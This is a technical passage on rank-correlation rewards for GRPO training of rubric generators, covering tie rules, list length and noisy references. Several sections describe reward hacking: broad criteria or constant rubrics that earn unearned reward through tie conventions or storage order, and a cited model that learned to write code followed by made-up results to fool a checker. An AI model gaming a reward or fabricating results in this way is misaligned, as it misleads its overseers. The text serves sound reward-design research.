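The failed run differed from the full method by starting from a model with no training on the task and by using a batch-wide reward. Song and colleagues didn't test slice rewards from the beginning or a batch-wide reward after the pointwise stage, so their ablations can't show whether the starting model or the reward caused the failure.

Another of their baselines suggests that the shared reward mattered more. They trained the same Qwen3-8B as a regression model to maximise the linear correlation between its ratings and the human ones, and it scored 46.44. This objective also depends on many ratings at once, but it is differentiable, so each rating gets its own gradient telling the optimiser whether to raise or lower it. An untrained model can evidently learn from a correlation when credit is assigned precisely to each rating. However,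 linear correlation is a somewhat different target from rho, and the regression model outputs a number without written reasoning.

*ERank* provides similar evidence. Its listwise reward also credits each score for its own rank. Without prior supervised training, reinforcement learning raised the average over four search benchmarks from 12.7 to 31.8, two points below the result with supervised training. So a listwise reward can work from a very low starting point, although part of ERank's reward also provides some pointwise guidance by keeping the scores of irrelevant documents close to reference scores.

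Starting skill still matters, especially for small models. *Rank-GRPO* normally begins with supervised training on example lists, and an ablation left this step out.

| Model size | NDCG@20 without supervised training | NDCG@20 with it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.043 | 0.108 | 60% |
| 1 billion | 0.088 | 0.115 | 23% |
| 3 billion | 0.104 | 0.128 | 19% |

GRPO can reinforce a good output only if the model sometimes produces one. Before any training, the smallest model had an NDCG@20 of 0.002, so it almost never recommended a relevant film. Supervised training also taught the models which films were in the catalogue and how to format the titles, both of which they would learn slowly from a ranking reward.

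### How long should the list be?

The effect of list length depends on whether outputs share the reward. If one rubric orders the whole list, each extra candidate is another test of that rubric, so a longer list makes the reward more reliable. The rho of a random order has a standard deviation of 0.58 with four candidates, 0.33 with ten and 0.23 with 20. The main drawback is that a longer list needs more evaluator calls. If many outputs share one correlation, a longer list dilutes the credit for each output.

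Slice rewards are somewhere in between, because each output has its own reward but its rank depends on the others. Song and colleagues tested five slice sizes:

| Prompts in each slice | Spearman's rho × 100 |
|---|---|
| 16 | 47.16 |
| 24 | 48.18 |
| 32 | 47.44 |
| 40 | 47.18 |
| 48 | 46.78 |

They suggest that small slices give an unstable signal and that large ones make the ranking too complex to learn. With 48 prompts per slice, the result is almost the same as with no slice reward. However, the slice size is also the number of prompts in each update. If every run made the same number of passes through the data, the run with slices of 48 had half as many updates as the run with slices of 24. Fewer updates could explain at least part of the decline, and the differences between 16, 32 and 40 are small enough to be noise.

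Another option is to break a long ranking into smaller decisions. *R1-Ranker* (2025) compares a model that writes a full ranking for a single reward with one that repeatedly removes the least likely candidate and receives a reward for each removal. The second design shows which decision earned each reward, but it needs more steps. Its passage-ranking tasks have only five to nine candidates, so the number of steps stays manageable.

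### When every output earns the same reward

Precise credit assignment doesn't help when all the outputs in a group earn the same reward. Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth ran into this problem in *RLRank*, where they trained small language models to reorder search results with rewards from a stronger ranking model. They call it a "zero-gradient deadlock". A weak model can get stuck this way if, for example, every imperfect list earns zero.

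Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth's solution was to give partial rewards. For example, a list that repeats one document could earn more than an unreadable answer, and a valid but badly ordered list could earn more than either. After the change, a listwise model with 1 billion parameters reached an NDCG@10 of 0.854 in 515 training steps, about 3% of a full run. A 3-billion-parameter model that compared two documents at a time chose the right one 76.1% of the time after 396 steps. They found the listwise version much more sample-efficient, and it uses only one model call per query instead of one for every pair of documents.

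Partial rewards have to favour something useful, though. If they mostly reward formatting, they restart training without teaching the model to rank.

Rewards can also tie because the reference is sparse. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examined a film recommender trained with Rank-GRPO, which rewards titles that real people suggested for the same request. Different people suggest different films, so a good recommendation gets no reward if the person who happened to answer didn't mention it. In more than half of the comparisons between eight lists, all eight got the same reward. Where the rewards differed, much of the difference was luck, since the choice of respondent accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

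The paper's remedy is to average the reward over several respondents, which removes noise and reduces the training needed. But when the averages are very close together, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify the effect of one person's opinion.

### Different rewards, but nothing to learn

A more puzzling failure occurred when most groups did have different rewards. Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *RE3RANK*, trained a system to rank 50 passages by how useful they are for answering a question. A generator reads the question and the passages and writes a reasoning trace. A second model, the scorer, then reads the trace, and each passage's score is the amount of attention the scorer pays to it while processing the trace. (Attention here is a quantity inside the model that determines how much one piece of text influences the processing of another.)

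Like a rubric, the trace is free text that another model uses to order candidates. Each trace also gets its own reward, so outputs don't share credit. The reward was NDCG@10, not a rank correlation, but the question is still whether GRPO can teach a generator to write text that produces a better order.

Yan and colleagues first trained the scorer on traces from an untrained Qwen3-4B generator, then froze the scorer and trained the generator. Most prompts were unsuitable for training the generator because the rankings were already good. The average reward was 0.920, and in 73% of groups all eight traces received the same reward. Keeping only the 6,633 prompts with a reward below 0.9 reduced the share of tied groups to 18%.

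Even so, the generator didn't improve. Its reward stayed near 0.60 for 200 GRPO updates while the generator drifted steadily away from the starting model. Training with PPO produced the same pattern. The table shows average results over nine benchmarks.

| Training | NDCG@10 × 100 |
|---|---|
| Scorer only | 81.83 |
| Scorer, then generator with GRPO | 81.77 |
| Scorer, then generator with PPO | 81.90 |
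| Scorer and generator together, without reinforcement learning | 82.23 |

They offer three explanations:

- Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing good outputs more likely, and a trace that works well for one question may not reflect a way of writing that helps with others.
- The scorer had learned from the untrained generator's traces, so it may not respond well to a new style.
- The scorer was imperfect. Even the best of eight traces averaged only 0.684 on these prompts, so better traces could raise the reward only so far.

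The first explanation fits the training curves well. At 16 prompts per update, 200 updates cover 3,200 prompts, fewer than half of those available. The generator was therefore trained on new questions throughout, and its reward could rise only if what it learned from earlier questions also worked on new ones.

GRPO's normalisation would make this worse. If the rewards in a group are roughly normally distributed, the best of eight is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A gap between 0.60 and 0.684 then implies a standard deviation of about 0.06, and dividing by it multiplies the differences by around 16. If those differences come from chance features of each trace, the updates will be large and in inconsistent directions. That would change the model without improving it, which is what happened.

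The run was also short, with 25,600 sampled traces, while Kang and colleagues' training of a rubric generator involved about 480,000 rubrics. A weak pattern might have taken more than the run's 200 updates to learn. But there was little left to gain, because even training both models together scored only 0.40 points higher than training the scorer alone.

That joint training passes the ranking loss back through the scorer to the generator, using an approximation that treats the choice of each token as continuous. Each token gets its own signal, which is much more precise than a single reward for a trace of up to 1,024 tokens. But the scorer can also adapt to the generator's new traces, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

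A ranking reward can work even when another model applies the generated text. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write summaries of users from several sources of data. Training with a listwise ranking reward substantially raised the reward on validation data. The summaries were shorter and less detailed than those from models trained to support predictions of single actions, which the paper attributes to ranking being the easier task.

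Rubric training allows a simple check for this kind of failure before GRPO begins. The generator doesn't see the candidates, so one can sample eight rubrics for a prompt and compute their rewards on two separate candidate lists. If the rubrics that do well on one list also tend to do well on the other, the rewards reflect real differences between the rubrics. If they don't, GRPO will mostly reinforce chance differences, even when few groups have tied rewards.

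## What happens to the reward when candidates tie?

When a rubric gives two candidates the same score, the reward depends on how the training code ranks ties. That ranking can determine whether GRPO reinforces a useless rubric.

### Why rubrics produce ties

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two responses tie when the weights of the criteria they meet add up to the same normalised score. With k equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, only k + 1 scores are possible. Suppose each candidate meets each criterion independently half the time. The probability that two candidates tie is then

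C(2k, k) / 4ᵏ

where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. This is 31% for three criteria and 23% for six. With four candidates, 95% of lists have at least one tie with three criteria, and 83% do with six. Easy criteria make ties more frequent. If candidates meet each of three criteria 90% of the time, 59% of pairs tie.

Unequal weights help avoid ties, but only if different combinations of criteria have different totals. The DepthCrafter rubric has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so an action that meets only the first criterion ties with one that meets only the other two. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, all eight combinations would have different scores. Rounding errors can also make tied scores look different. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so code should round the scores before ranking them.

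Language models produce many ties even when they give numerical scores. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that when GPT-4 scored translations of the same sentence, 47% to 70% of pairs tied, depending on the languages. At most 1.3% of pairs tied with COMET-22, a model trained to predict translation quality as a decimal number.

One way to break ties is to add finer scores. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses rubrics with two types of criteria: hard rules, which a response either meets or doesn't, and principles, which the evaluator scores from 0 to 100. The total is the number of hard rules met plus the average principle score divided by 101. The second part is always below 1, so it only separates responses that meet the same number of hard rules. When a teacher model wrote such rubrics and applied them to 41,388 pairs of responses,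 about 5% of the pairs still tied.

### A rubric that scores every candidate alike

The usual formula for rho works only if each ranking uses every number from 1 to n exactly once, which isn't true when candidates tie. In the earlier example, all four candidates meet the rubric's three easy criteria, so they share places 1 to 4. The standard convention gives each of them the average of those places, 2.5.

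If all four candidates tie, each gets the average rank of 2.5. The differences from the reference ranks are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares add up to 5. Spearman's formula gives ρ = 1 − 30/60 = 0.5, so the rescaled reward, (1 + ρ)/2, is 0.75. A random order earns 0.5 on average, and only 5 of the 24 possible strict orders earn more than 0.75.

A longer list doesn't help. With n candidates, everyone's average rank is (n + 1)/2, so

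Σd² = Σ(i − (n + 1)/2)² = (n³ − n)/12

*Robust Updating of a Risk Prediction Model by Integrating External Ranking Information* (2026) derives this sum in full. Putting it into the formula for rho gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × (n³ − n)/12 / (n³ − n) = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5

On difficult tasks, few honest attempts reach a rho of 0.5. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rank laboratory experiments by their measured outcomes, and the best agent's average rho was 0.478 after adjusting for which tasks it completed. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models rank long documents, and only 12 of 32 combinations of model and prompt averaged above 0.5. Both benchmarks compute rho correctly, but with the short formula, constant scores would have received 0.5 and beaten most of these systems.

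The general definition of Spearman's rho is the ordinary linear correlation between two sets of ranks:

ρ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are a candidate's ranks in the two orderings, with averages x̄ and ȳ. This version handles partial ties, but if every candidate has the same rank in one ordering, it becomes 0/0, for which software usually returns "not a number". If one reward in a GRPO group has that value, the group's mean is undefined, and so are all eight advantages.

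Dropping such rubrics from the group isn't a good solution. A dropped rubric gets no advantage value, so the update doesn't discourage it, even if every other rubric in the group ranked the candidates well.

Deutsch and colleagues found a similar loophole, which they call the "NaN problem", in evaluations of translation metrics. The evaluation averaged a rank correlation over many source sentences and left out any sentence where the correlation was undefined. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few broad buckets, many difficult sentences had only tied scores, so they were left out and the average correlation rose by a large margin.

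Other conventions give different answers. The table shows the reward for a constant rubric with four candidates.

| Treatment of the tie | Rho | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average ranks, short formula | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average ranks, general definition | undefined | undefined |
| Rank 1 for everyone, short formula | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Storage order, if the list is stored from best to worst | 1 | 1 |
| Storage order, if the list is stored at random | 0 on average | 0.5 on average |

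It is easy to store candidates from best to worst by mistake. Many sorting functions, including Python's, keep tied items in their original order. If the data file lists candidates in reference order, a rubric that gives every candidate the same score gets a perfect reward, and any other tie is also broken correctly. Shuffling the candidates before storing them prevents this. Tu and colleagues list their experiments in random order, and in 22 of the official runs on their public tasks the agent submitted that same order. If the files had listed the experiments by outcome, those runs would have had perfect scores.

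Kang and colleagues print the short formula but don't give a rule for tied scores. Their code may handle ties properly, so the omission isn't evidence of a flaw in Co-ReAct. But anyone who reimplements the method from the paper has to choose a rule. The obvious choice is to use average ranks in the printed formula, which gives a reward of 0.75 to a constant rubric, one that scores every candidate the same. The mean in the worked group of eight rewards was 0.625, so GRPO would reinforce such a rubric in that group.

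### When leaving a tie pays

The general definition removes the unearned reward for constant scores, but it can still give a tie a higher expected reward than a guess. Suppose a rubric correctly ranks A first and D last, but has only an even chance of ordering B and C correctly. Guessing gives a rho of 1 or 0.8, which averages 0.9. If B and C tie instead, the induced ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, and rho is 4.5/√(5 × 4.5), or 0.949.

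Ordering B and C gives a higher expected reward than leaving them tied only if the expected rho exceeds 0.949. If p is the probability of getting the order right, the expected rho is 0.8 + 0.2p, so p has to be above 74%. A rubric that gets the order right 70% of the time contains useful information about B and C, but its average reward is lower than that of a rubric that leaves them tied.

The advantage comes from the denominator. Ties reduce the spread of the induced ranks, and the general definition divides by that spread. For t tied candidates, it takes the average rho from random tie-breaking and divides it by

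√(1 − (t³ − t)/(n³ − n))

For one tied pair among four candidates, the divisor is √0.9. Dividing by it raises 0.9 to 0.949 but 0.1 only to 0.105, and makes negative values more negative. A generator therefore gains from ties mainly when it already orders the other candidates well. The short formula with average ranks adds more, and the amount, (t³ − t)/(2(n³ − n)), doesn't depend on how good the ranking is. With four candidates, it adds 0.05 for a tied pair, 0.2 for three tied candidates and 0.5 for all four.

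The generator can produce more ties by writing fewer or broader criteria, though it can't target a particular pair, such as B and C, because it doesn't see the candidates. If a rubric has a single yes-or-no criterion that only A and B meet, its rho is 0.894. That is higher than the 0.8 for a rubric that separates all four candidates but swaps two neighbours. But an agent using the single criterion to pick the best action would have to choose between A and B at random.

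### Kendall's tau and the strict rule

Kendall's tau makes the treatment of ties easier to see because it counts pairs. Let C be the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D the number in opposite orders, and N the total number of pairs. The two common versions are

τ-a = (C − D) / N

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. If B and C tie and the other five pairs are right, tau-a is 5/6, or 0.833. Guessing gives 1 or 0.667, which also averages 0.833. Tau-a is therefore neutral between a tie and a coin toss, and it gives a constant rubric 0 without any special rule. Tau-b is 5/√30, or 0.913, so it favours the tie, and it is undefined for constant scores.

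Researchers who evaluate rankings often prefer tau-b. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that tau-a may underestimate the correlation when there are ties, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses tau-b because ties are common in its data. But tau-a's lower value is an advantage in a training reward, because the generator should get less reward for pairs it hasn't ordered.

Translation researchers have tried more extreme rules. In 2013, the main annual evaluation of translation measures used a version of tau that ignored tied pairs, so a rubric that ordered one pair correctly and tied the rest would have scored 1. In several other years, the evaluation counted a tied pair as an error. The table compares these rules, assuming that the reference has no ties and that the rubric orders every pair except B and C correctly. The last column gives the probability of guessing the order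 of B and C correctly above which breaking the tie raises the expected reward.

| Measure | B and C tied | All four tied | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau, ignoring tied pairs | 1 | undefined | 100% |
| Rho, short formula with average ranks | 0.95 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Rho, general definition | 0.949 | undefined | 74% |
| Tau-b | 0.913 | undefined | 74% |
| Rho, random tie-breaking (average) | 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
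| Tau-a | 0.833 | 0 | 50% |
| Tau, counting ties as errors | 0.667 | −1 | 0% |

Liu and Wang apply the strictest rule to pairs when they train their rubric generator with GRPO. The reward is 1 if the preferred response scores strictly higher, and 0 if the scores are tied or reversed. This strongly encourages the generator to separate the responses, even by criteria unrelated to quality. Suppose a rubric orders 80% of pairs correctly and ties the other 20%. Adding a tiny score for an irrelevant feature that differs between the responses would break all the ties, half of them correctly, and raise the average reward from 0.8 to 0.9.

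Deutsch and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Under the version of tau that counts ties as errors, an evaluator based on GPT-3.5 scored −0.344 on English-to-German translations. Breaking its ties at random raised the score to about 0.15, a gain of about half a point, without improving its judgments. COMET-22, which rarely produces ties, gained only about 0.005.

### Ties in the reference ranking

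The reference ranking can also contain ties. If one judge ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, their Borda totals are 2 for A, 5 for B, 5 for C and 8 for D, so B and C tie. Kang and colleagues accept decision points with two usable rankings, where a single swap of neighbouring candidates is enough to produce a tie. Ties can also occur with three judges. If all three rank D last but order the others A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A, B and C tie with a total of 6 each.

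Sorting these totals without a tie rule puts B or C first arbitrarily, for example by their order in the file. GRPO then treats that order as correct. If a group of eight rubrics all rank A first and D last, but four put B above C and four put C above B, half get a reward of 1.0 and half get 0.9. Their advantages are then +1 and −1, so the whole ranking signal comes from a pair on which the judges had no joint preference.

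Giving tied candidates their average rank in the reference fixes this. Either strict order of B and C then has a rho of 0.949, so the eight rubrics earn the same reward, but a strict order can no longer reach 1. Tied measurements occur in 33 of the 100 public tasks that Tu and colleagues built, and on one of them the highest possible score is 0.956. The lower maximum does no harm in GRPO, because the rubrics in a group share the same reference ranking and therefore the same maximum.

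However, a rubric that also ties B and C would get the full 1.0. Whether it should score higher than a rubric that gives a strict order depends on why B and C tied. If they are equally good, the matching tie is correct. If the judges disagreed and their votes cancelled out, there is little reason to reward a rubric for reproducing the tie. Tau-a gives 0.833 whether the rubric ties B and C or ranks one above the other, so it neither rewards nor penalises the matching tie.

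In the data Deutsch and colleagues used, ties mostly meant equal quality. Expert translators had counted errors, and up to 53% of pairs were tied, usually because neither translation had errors. Deutsch and colleagues argue that a measure should get credit for predicting these ties. In one of their examples, the experts give six translations scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One measure ties the first four correctly but swaps the last two, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which wrongly separates six tied pairs. Their tau-b values are nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.77.

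They propose measuring accuracy over all pairs instead, counting a tie as correct only if the experts' scores are also tied. The two measures then score 0.93 and 0.60. Chen and colleagues use the same rule for their main results. Its weakness as a training reward is that constant scores do well whenever the reference has many ties. On the English-to-German data, a measure that tied every pair scored 0.534, compared with 0.605 for the best measure.

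Another option is to leave out uncertain comparisons. Chen and colleagues exclude tied pairs from their creative-writing data, and Tu and colleagues avoided groups of experiments whose results were very close. For a rubric generator, this would mean removing B or C from the list, or skipping that pair when computing tau. This leaves less data to train on, but the removed pairs provided little useful signal.

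### Choosing a rule

For most rank-correlation rewards, the best default is probably a neutral rule, which gives the generator no incentive to seek or avoid ties. Random tie-breaking is neutral on average but noisy. If all eight rubrics in a group give every candidate the same score and each rubric's ties are broken separately, their rewards differ by chance, and GRPO turns those differences into full-sized advantages. Using the same random order for the whole group avoids this, because identical scores then earn identical rewards.

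It's also possible to compute the average over all random tie-breaks directly. For every group of t tied candidates in either ranking, add (t³ − t)/12 to the sum of squared differences. If T is the total of these additions, then

ρ = 1 − 6(Σd² + T) / (n³ − n)

For the constant rubric with four candidates, Σd² and T are both 5, so rho is 0 and the rescaled reward is 0.5. When only B and C tie, Σd² and T are both 0.5, so rho is 0.9, the same as the average from guessing their order. Tau-a also gives a tie the average value of guessing, but doesn't need T.

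The general definition of rho is the better choice if a tie that matches the reference should get a higher reward than a strict order, as when ties in the reference mean equal quality. It needs an explicit value for constant scores, and 0 is natural because constant scores are no better than a random order. A value of −1 would give a rubric that can't separate the candidates the same reward as one that ranks them exactly backwards. Even with 0, the definition favours broad criteria over distinctions that are right less than about three quarters of the time.

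A penalty for ties has the opposite effect. Adding even a small one to a neutral rule makes breaking a tie at random better than leaving it, so the generator can gain from criteria that separate candidates arbitrarily. The penalty makes more sense with the general definition, where about 0.05 per tied pair in a list of four would roughly cancel the bonus for leaving B and C tied. If the aim is just to reduce ties, finer scores are safer, because the extra distinctions raise the reward only when they agree with the reference ranking.

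## How do errors in the reference ranking and the evaluator affect training?

Even with a sensible rule for ties, a rubric can get the wrong reward because the judges put the candidates in the wrong order, the evaluator misapplied the criteria, or the list was so short that a poor rubric sorted it correctly by luck. Luck and random mistakes average out over enough data, but mistakes that the judges and the evaluator share don't.

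### Luck in short lists

Rho varies widely between random orders of four candidates, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Averaging rho over lists divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of lists, so it falls to 0.058 with 100 lists.

Suppose one generator's rubrics have an average rho of 0.5 and another's have 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 from list to list. On a single list, the better generator scores higher only about 61% of the time. Averaging over about 34 lists raises that to 95%.

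In GRPO, however, the eight rubrics in a group compete on one list. Adding decision points gives lucky results more chances to cancel out over many updates, but it doesn't make each comparison more reliable. A longer list does, and the evaluator costs about the same. Forty calls per rubric-writing policy cover either ten lists of four or one list of 40. For random orders, the standard deviation of the average correlation is 0.18 with the ten short lists and 0.16 with the long one.

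The number of pairs to judge grows faster, roughly with the square of the list's length. Kang and colleagues kept four of the 12 proposals at each decision point. Ranking all 12 would have cut the standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.30 but tripled the 1.9 million evaluator calls. Many of the extra proposals would also have been near-copies that nobody could order reliably.

### Spearman's attenuation formula

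Charles Spearman, who gave rho its name, showed in 1904 that errors in either of two measurements shrink the correlation between them. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. A measurement's reliability is the correlation between two independent repeats of it.

Suppose the reference ranking has a reliability of 0.7 and the evaluator's scores have a reliability of 0.6. Measured correlations then shrink on average by a factor of √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65, so a rubric with a true correlation of 0.8 gets 0.52 and one with 0.4 gets 0.26. The better rubric still earns the higher average reward, but the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Even a perfect rubric would average a correlation of only 0.65, or a reward of 0.82, so a training curve that levels off there may have reached the limit of its data.

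Grant reviews provide a real example. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human reviewers on 2,267 British applications. The reviewers' scores correlated with one another at an average rho of only 0.24. The scores from the best model, Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers and at 0.26 with the reviewers' average.

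Attenuation can explain that difference. If single reviewers have a reliability of 0.24, the average of three has a reliability of 0.49, and the formula predicts that the model's correlation should rise from 0.19 with one reviewer to 0.26 with the average. Under the same formula, a perfect scorer would have a correlation of only 0.49 with a single reviewer.

The members of the funding panels agreed more, with an average rho of 0.38, but the model's correlation with individual members was only 0.14. Agreement between judges measures reliability only if their errors are independent, and some of the panellists' agreement came from reading the same reviewers' scores and comments. The panellists also scored only shortlisted applications, which are harder to tell apart.

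The formula is a rough guide for short rank lists. It describes averages, so a single list can give a rho well above the true value. It also shrinks every correlation by the same factor, while ranking errors affect some correlations more than others. Suppose the right order is A, B, C, D, and the judges always place A and D correctly but order B and C at random. A rubric that swaps B and C and one that swaps A and B both have a true rho of 0.8. Against the judges' rankings, the first averages 0.9, the same as a perfect rubric, and the second averages 0.6.

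Rewording the criteria between two scorings of the same list tests the evaluator's reliability better than reusing the same rubric. At a temperature of zero, the same rubric gives almost the same scores both times, even if a small change of wording would alter them.

### Random error and shared bias

If errors are unrelated to the rubrics' content, better rubrics still earn more reward on average. Suppose the judges order B and C correctly 70% of the time. A rubric that orders this pair correctly earns 0.1 more than one that doesn't when the judges are right, and 0.1 less when they are wrong, so it earns 0.04 more on average.

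If the reference is biased, the worse rubric can agree with it more than the better one does. Suppose length is unrelated to quality among the candidates. One rubric's scores correlate 0.7 with quality and not at all with length, while another's correlate 0.3 with quality and 0.7 with length. The table shows how well each rubric agrees with three references, the last two of which both correlate 0.8 with quality.

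| What the reference reflects | Quality rubric | Length rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Quality and random error | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Quality and length | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Random error lowers both correlations by a fifth. Length bias makes the worse rubric score higher than the better one, and training on more lists would make that outcome more certain.

The effect of a bias also depends on whether the judges, the evaluator or both have it. If only the judges favour length, the generator has to write criteria that explicitly favour it, which a person reading the rubrics could notice. If only the evaluator favours length, its bias pulls the induced ranking away from the reference, so precise criteria that leave little room for that bias earn more reward. If both favour length, a vague criterion such as "the action is thorough" can do well, because the evaluator will apply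 it much as the judges would.

### Gemini as judge, evaluator and grader

In Co-ReAct, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both a judge and the evaluator. A rubric that only asked for the most useful next action might therefore lead Gemini to reproduce its own ranking, which already makes up a third of the reference.

If the three judges' rankings have an average pairwise correlation of 0.5, each judge's ranking has a correlation of about 0.82 with the panel average, compared with 0.61 for an outside model that agrees equally well with each judge. On the 0-to-1 scale, a panel judge therefore scores about 0.10 higher, the same gain as correcting one swapped pair of neighbours. This doesn't matter if every rubric in a group benefits equally, but vague rubrics should benefit more than precise ones.

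Gemini models also scored both benchmarks. If Gemini has a preference that the other judges don't share, it could have raised both the training reward and the final scores. That preference would have to persist through many steps, from the choice of a search action to a report written by a different model, so this is a reason for doubt rather than evidence that the gains aren't real. Kang and colleagues report no human ranking of the actions or human grading of the answers, either of which would help show whether this happened.

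### How well do language models rank?

Chen and colleagues measured rho between language-model judges and human experts on lists of four, the same length as in Co-ReAct. The lists came from two datasets, one of scientific surveys that experts ranked separately for structure and content, and one of the DeepResearchBench reports, which experts scored. The judges in this table had no rubric or reference material.

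| Judge | Survey structure | Survey content | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

With 41 survey topics, the average correlation for random rankings would fall within about 0.18 of zero 95% of the time. The first three judges are clearly better than chance on the surveys, but GPT-5.2 isn't distinguishable from chance. Evidently, a well-known model isn't a safe choice of judge unless it has been tested on the task.

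Giving the judges a rubric raised rho on the research reports for all eight models and settings tested, to between 0.41 and 0.55. On survey content, it lowered rho for seven of the eight, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where rho fell from 0.83 to 0.59. So a rubric can make an evaluator worse at ranking candidates.

Some errors, such as an evaluator's preference for a particular position, are easy to turn into noise. When the order of two creative texts was swapped, Kimi-K2.6 gave contradictory verdicts in 11% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 79%. Shuffling the candidates, as in Co-ReAct, makes the effect of this preference random with respect to quality.

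Shuffling does not correct an evaluator's preference for length or apparent thoroughness. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences dealt with orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

### Three judges, about 1.4 votes

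A panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. Averaging three independent judges would cut the variance of their error to 33% of a single judge's. With this much correlation, it falls only to 71%.

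Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a panel that included two of Co-ReAct's judges. Nine models from seven families classified whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority label from 100 human annotators as the reference. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

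Of all 36 pairs of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Kohli tested GPT-4o rather than the GPT-5 in Co-ReAct's panel, and GPT-4o's errors had a correlation of 0.59 with Claude's and 0.52 with Gemini's. A panel of these three would again be worth about 1.4 independent judges. The task was classification rather than ranking, so the figure for Co-ReAct's panel may differ. But using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent.

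Asking for written reasoning, as Kang and colleagues did, raised the average correlation in Kohli's panel from 0.39 to 0.46. RRC includes an option to ask the same judge a question several times and take the majority answer. This can remove random variation in the judge's answers, but not its consistent preferences.

### GRPO with deliberately corrupted rewards

Several experiments have tested how deliberately corrupting right-or-wrong rewards affects training. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards at random while training two small models on school maths with Dr. GRPO. The table gives the models' final accuracy, measured with correct rewards.

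| Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 15% | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% | 40% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 48.4% | 35.0% |

They prove that errors multiply the reward's average contribution to the Dr. GRPO update by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In the bottom row, a tenth of it is left. Ranking rewards behave similarly. If a fraction q of the reference rankings were replaced with random orders, every rubric's expected rho would be multiplied by exactly 1 − q, because a random order contributes zero on average.

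El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, training settles at a lower success rate than it would without the noise, however long it runs, because the noise doesn't weaken the penalty. That rate is still higher than the starting model's.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate random errors only delayed training on long decimal sums. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes the larger losses partly to El Mansouri and colleagues' setup, which had a fixed number of passes through the data, a drift penalty and no clipping. Kang and colleagues also used a drift penalty and only two passes, so random errors may have both slowed their training and lowered their final result.

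A wrong reference ranking affects all eight rubrics in a group, while the evaluator can make a separate mistake on each one. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar contrast in a code-generation experiment. Flipping the rewards of whole groups up to 15% of the time kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. With groups of eight, flipping 10% of individual rewards puts at least one error in 57% of groups. This suggests that a cheap, erratic evaluator could do more damage than an occasional bad reference ranking.

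Systematic errors were much worse. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy reached 85.6% when the model was trained with a clean checker.

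The difference depended largely on whether outputs with the rewarded feature tended to be better or worse than average. By analogy, a bias toward longer candidates should do limited harm if those candidates are usually better, but much more if they are usually worse.

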